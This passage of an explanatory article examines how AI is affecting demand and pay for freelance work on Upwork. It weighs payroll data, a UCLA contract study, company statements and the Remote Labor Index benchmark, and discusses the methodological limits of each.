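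Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on the reasons companies give. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting workers. If AI caused this decline, it did so before any agent was known to complete 3% of the RLI's projects.

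Brand and Burnham think an agent that passed nearly every project would change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking. They expect this because the briefs are self-contained, unlike much of an employee's work.

The argument is stronger for employees than for freelancers. An architect at a firm may hand the furniture layouts to an agent and still have plenty to do, but a freelancer who sells furniture layouts loses the whole sale if the client gives the job to an agent.

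OpenAI's economists also doubt that AI will eliminate every occupation whose tasks it can do. Their *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons, including that some customers want to deal with a person and some institutions need someone to be accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand. In the floor plan example, designers would work as many hours as before if clients ordered twice as many plans at half the price. OpenAI benefits from reassuring people about jobs, but the reasoning is standard economics. Nobody knows how much more of each service people would buy if prices fell.

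Mazeika and colleagues argue that sufficiently general AI could also take over the new kinds of jobs that technology creates, which people often cite in reply to fears about automation. That would depend on whether AI could learn unfamiliar work about as quickly as people do. The RLI can't test this, because its 240 projects are fixed and all involve work that people were already selling.

### What happened to demand on Upwork

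Freelance markets are a good place to look for early effects of automation, because a company that needs less design work can stop posting freelance jobs without having to decide whether to dismiss an employee.

The first studies covered the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, and that experienced freelancers did worse than others. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings in which demand for easily automated work fell 21% relative to demand for manual work. The results differ partly because one study counted contracts and the other counted job postings, many of which may never have led to a contract.

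A newer study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang work at UCLA's business school, so they have less at stake in the results than Upwork or an AI company.

They gave each freelancer's line of work an exposure score from the 2023 set. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the maximum in their data. They then compared how the number of contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed categories. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected the whole platform equally, such as a weak economy. It assumes that the number of contracts in each category would have followed parallel trends without AI.

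Demand in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one, and the gap was 9.6% in the last year of the data. Most freelancers are far below the maximum exposure. The average score is about 0.25, for which the same estimates imply a relative fall of about 2% to 3%.

The true effect could well be larger. More than half of the quarterly records contain no contracts, so Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. When a freelancer goes from one contract to none, this measure treats the change as a fall from two to one, or 50%, even though the freelancer has lost all of that work. The sample also excludes freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, who may have lost the most work.

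Another problem is that AI may have affected the comparison group too. The 2023 scores rate audio and music production as unexposed, yet the RLI agents of 2025 succeeded at making sound effects and separating vocals from music. If AI has reduced demand for audio work, comparing translators with audio producers understates the loss. The scores also depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues cite a replication with three newer models in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

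But the estimate could overstate the fall in demand, because the sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022. A job that went to someone who joined later looks like lost demand. If newcomers took more work from established translators than from established photographers, part of the 7.0% reflects competition rather than a shrinking market.

### Cheaper freelancers gained ground

Siddiq and Zhang also studied what clients look for when they hire. They built a statistical model that predicts a freelancer's contracts from their self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. To find out how much each factor contributes to the prediction, they ran the model with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged the difference each factor made.

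After ChatGPT's release, the first three became less important in the most exposed categories, by a combined 7.8% relative to unexposed ones. Much of this decline follows arithmetically from the fall in demand. The hourly rate became 1.1% more important even though demand was falling, which is a more informative result.

Clients might pay more attention to price because a high price suggests quality, or because a low price saves money. To find out which, the researchers compared the more expensive half of freelancers with the cheaper half. The expensive half had always won more contracts. In the most exposed categories, its lead shrank by an extra 3.2% over the whole period, which could be chance, and by an extra 7.9% in the last year, which is unlikely to be chance. Clients were therefore moving towards cheaper freelancers.

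The researchers call this the commoditization of labour. In earlier experiments, AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones, so the quality of their output became more similar. A client who expects two translators to deliver similar text has little reason to pay more for the one with better credentials. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers could not follow individual clients. The averages would change in the same way if the clients who cared most about quality left Upwork, even if no client's preferences changed.

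The study also had only each freelancer's posted rate from March 2026, so it can show that work moved to cheaper freelancers, but not that individual freelancers cut their prices.

### Contracts of $500 or less

Upwork's account has become less optimistic. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported the company's finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* called the substitution "real, but limited and transitional". Later, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, management said on the first-quarter 2026 earnings call that the spread of AI was clearly reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less.

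Upwork earns money when clients hire, so an admission that AI is reducing its orders is more credible than its claims about new opportunities. The admission isn't conclusive, because a company that loses business may prefer to blame something outside its control.

The median RLI project cost $200, well within this price range. If prices follow the log-normal curve the researchers describe, about 73% of the projects cost $500 or less. When Upwork reported the decline, the best agent was failing about 96% of RLI projects. Clients were giving freelancers fewer small jobs while agents could complete very few of the small ones in the test.

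Part of the explanation is that these small jobs differ from those in the RLI. Huxiu's examples include translating an ordinary document, designing an event poster, writing product descriptions and making minor changes to a website. The RLI contains very little writing, and its $200 projects include 3D models and animations.

Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

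These counts have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the decline AI caused. IT and networking postings fell by 27%, more than translation postings, although translation is the most exposed category in the UCLA study. Something other than exposure to language models must have contributed. The difference between entry-level jobs and the rest is more informative, because a general slump on Upwork would not obviously reduce entry-level postings more than others.

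### Larger budgets and the pay for AI work

OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study on 10 November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* emphasises that demand is shifting, clients want new combinations of skills, and AI-related projects have larger budgets.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on an Indian business site, reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings in the same subcategory and month, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days when the job was AI-related.

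The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for more work. If the same jobs had both 52% larger budgets and 41% more hours, pay per hour would be about 8% higher. This is only a rough estimate, because the budgets come from fixed-price postings and the hours from hourly contracts. The study also describes associations, so it doesn't show that adding AI to a project makes a client pay more. Clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

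The two companies are business partners. The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) says clients can search for freelancers and draft job postings inside ChatGPT, and HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT* mentions an earlier deal on AI training and certificates for freelancers. Both companies gain if clients post more AI projects and freelancers learn to do them. This interest shows more in the emphasis on budgets than in the numbers, because a 1.5% difference in hourly rates does little to promote AI skills.

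It is also far below the 34% hourly premium for AI-related work that Upwork (2026) reported in a July 2026 press release. One figure measures actual pay and the other measures posted rates. But the joint study also compared jobs within the same subcategory, which removes the effect of AI work being more common in well-paid fields such as programming.

The same release also reports that earnings per contract for generative AI and creative production fell by 13% in a year. The number of contracts rose by 90%, so total earnings from such work still grew by about 65%. Whether the typical freelancer earned more depends on how many people shared the money. In Upwork's survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, the proportion who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year, so competition may well have increased.

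### Why demand can fall while agents fail

A model that cannot complete a freelance project on its own may still be good enough when the client directs it. A shop owner making a poster with ChatGPT, for example, can reject the first nine versions, correct the wording and choose the tenth, but nobody could guide the RLI agents this way.

People use AI for work outside their own occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users. Of the work messages that clearly belonged to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. The analysis does not show how many of these users would otherwise have hired someone. A salesperson who asks about a customer dataset may have saved a colleague's time, or may be looking at the data for the first time.

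A client may also accept worse work at a much lower price, as many small businesses would for a poster that will be on the wall for a week. The RLI's evaluators had to ignore this trade-off.

Finally, clients may still hire freelancers but pay them less, because they know AI has made the work faster or because more people can now do it. Each of these changes would affect a freelance platform's records differently.

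| What changes | Job postings | Contracts | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients do the work themselves with AI | Fall | Fall | Average may rise as small jobs disappear |
| Clients accept lower-quality AI work | Fall | Fall | Average may rise as small jobs disappear |
| Clients pay less for AI-assisted freelancers | Steady or rise | Steady or rise, with more going to cheaper people | Falls per contract |
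| More people freelance | Steady | Fall per freelancer | Falls |

The fall in writing and translation postings fits the first two rows, because a client who only wanted a lower price would still have posted the job. The growth in generative AI contracts at lower average pay fits the third row, as does the shift towards cheaper freelancers in the UCLA data. More than one of these changes is probably happening, in different kinds of work.

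The available data can't distinguish between the first two rows, because both show up on the platform only as a missing job. A client who stops ordering product descriptions may think ChatGPT writes them as well as a freelancer did, or may find its versions worse but adequate. To tell the difference, researchers would have to collect what former clients now make with AI and have evaluators compare it with freelancers' work, much as the Remote Labor Index did with the work of AI agents.

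Average earnings per contract are also ambiguous, because they can fall when clients pay less for the same job or when they order smaller jobs. Upwork could distinguish the two by tracking what clients pay for work they order repeatedly, such as a monthly newsletter design.

Researchers could also test whether the automation rate predicts any of these losses, because the RLI team sorted its projects by Upwork's categories and Siddiq and Zhang have contract data for Upwork's subcategories. If demand has fallen most in the categories where agents complete the most projects, the RLI would be useful as an early warning for freelancers. If demand has fallen just as much where agents still fail, clients' own use of AI would be a better warning sign.
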